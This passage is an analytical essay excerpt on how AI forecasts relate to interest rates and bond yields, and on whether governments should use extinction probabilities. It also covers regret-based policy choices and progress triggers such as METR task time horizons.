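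The formula also leaves things out. Decker (2025) argues in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy something far more valuable in 2040, such as a cure for ageing, people might save more today, and rates would fall. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could cancel the effect of growth on rates, but expected extinction would still raise them. They also show that uncertainty about growth pushes rates down, because people save in case things go badly. With σ at 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in growth would lower the rate by two percentage points.

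Other models differ on whether interest rates would rise or fall, even when they assume that AI will do most human work. Blockworks, a financial publisher, describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca. In one, rates rise because people rush to invest so that they will own a share of AI's future earnings. In the other, AI can lower rates while growth accelerates.

Bond markets' reactions to AI news are just as hard to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 dates on which leading companies released new models. Yields on long-term bonds, meaning the returns they offer at current prices, fell around these dates and stayed lower for weeks. For some bonds, the fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. The declines were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

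In a simple model, a fall in yields like this means that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. "Extreme" covers human extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters, and researchers cannot use yields to tell the two apart. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors are no less optimistic. AI might enrich people who save a large share of their income, or improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

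AI companies also affect interest rates simply by borrowing. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, about twice the total for all of 2025. The 30-year US real yield was then about 3%, near an 18-year high, and many investors blamed both this borrowing and government deficits. Building data centres may show that a company's managers are confident, but the resulting rise in yields doesn't mean that bond investors share their view.

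Others doubt that AI has raised yields much. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, added up the changes in the underlying US real rate around AI news and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, during a period when the rate rose overall. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, long-term yields held steady, and Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, took this as a sign that deficits had pushed yields up. One week of trading is weak evidence for that, but the dispute shows that economists are still far from being able to infer a forecast of AI's effects from the bond market.

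### Should governments use extinction probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see only three ways to justify such an estimate to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar past events, calculate from a trusted theory, or appeal to personal judgement backed by a good record. Astronomers can use the first two to estimate how often a large asteroid will hit Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. For AI there are no similar events and no such theory, so forecasters can only appeal to judgement.

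A good forecasting record can't support judgement about very rare events. If one forecaster knew the true probability of every event, and another was identical except for never going below 1%, the second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet with Brier scores, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. It would take about 100 million with the *logarithmic score*, which penalizes forecasters more heavily the less probability they gave to what happened. That score also gives forecasters a reason to err on the high side, because anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

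Their other argument, about legitimacy, is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. If it banned companies from releasing powerful models for anyone to download, it would place a definite burden on many people because of a danger it couldn't demonstrate. Multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss makes the problem worse. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify almost any measure, even if the 1% has no basis.

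Critics reply that governments have to decide anyway, and that their decisions imply a probability even if they refuse to state one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. On expected costs alone, the rule is worthwhile if the chance without it is above 0.02%. An official who accepts these figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower.

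Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving numbers themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% estimate of the risk as optimistic, they said it was about a thousand times too high to be called that, which implies a threshold of about 0.015%. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on the essay, a reader asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether policies should also work well if the risk is high.

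They answer part of this by arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof, so doubt does not count equally on both sides. That principle is reasonable for a ban on publishing models, but less persuasive for a cheap precaution such as paying for safety tests, which restricts freedom very little.

The critics are right that a decision implies a threshold, but that threshold isn't an estimate of the actual probability. The 0.02% in the example is what someone has to believe to reject the rule, whether or not the belief is true. Governments can use probabilities in this limited way without treating a survey's 5% as a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor do favour forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as AI's economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

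### Choosing without agreed probabilities

People who can't agree on the odds may still agree on a policy that works across many scenarios. Sarma and colleagues, for example, recommend continuing public support for testing by organizations outside the AI companies, using some questions that developers never see. The tests help buyers tell good products from bad ones if progress is slow, and may reveal dangerous abilities early if it is fast.

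This table compares that choice with two others. The values are invented and use a scale where 100 is the best result. *Regret* is how much lower a choice's value is than that of the best choice for the same future.

| Choice | Value if AI is easy to control | Value if AI is hard to control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Pay for independent testing | 99 | 40 | 30 |
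| Halt development | 60 | 70 | 40 |

Testing is not the best choice in either future, but it has the smallest worst-case regret, which can be calculated without assigning probabilities. People who assign probabilities would also choose testing if they put the chance that AI is hard to control between about 2.4% and 57%. Someone at 5% and someone at 50% could therefore support the same budget despite disagreeing about the danger.

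This doesn't remove every disagreement. A person who put the chance at 0.1% would still do nothing, unless testing subtracted less than about 0.04 points instead of one. The method also works only if people agree on the values in the table. Anyone who thinks a halt would cause millions of deaths by delaying cures will want a number much lower than 60.

The other approach is to decide in advance what to do when a particular sign appears. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise that assumption once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. A government could prepare emergency powers or extra security for AI companies now and put them into effect only when AI reaches that point, so opponents who think it is decades away lose little by agreeing to the plan.

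The transition may not be decades away. In METR's November 2026 results, the best models could complete tasks that take people about one working week. If this time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach three weeks in about six months.

A trigger like this needs exact wording, because a model that succeeds at half of its three-week projects may be far from succeeding at 80% of them. A near miss can be awkward, as when METR's calculation from one of Anthropic's indicators fell just short of the company's threshold of a doubled pace of progress. The sign also has to come early enough. If a safeguard takes a year to build and the danger arrives six months after the sign, the government has to pick an earlier sign and accept more false alarms.
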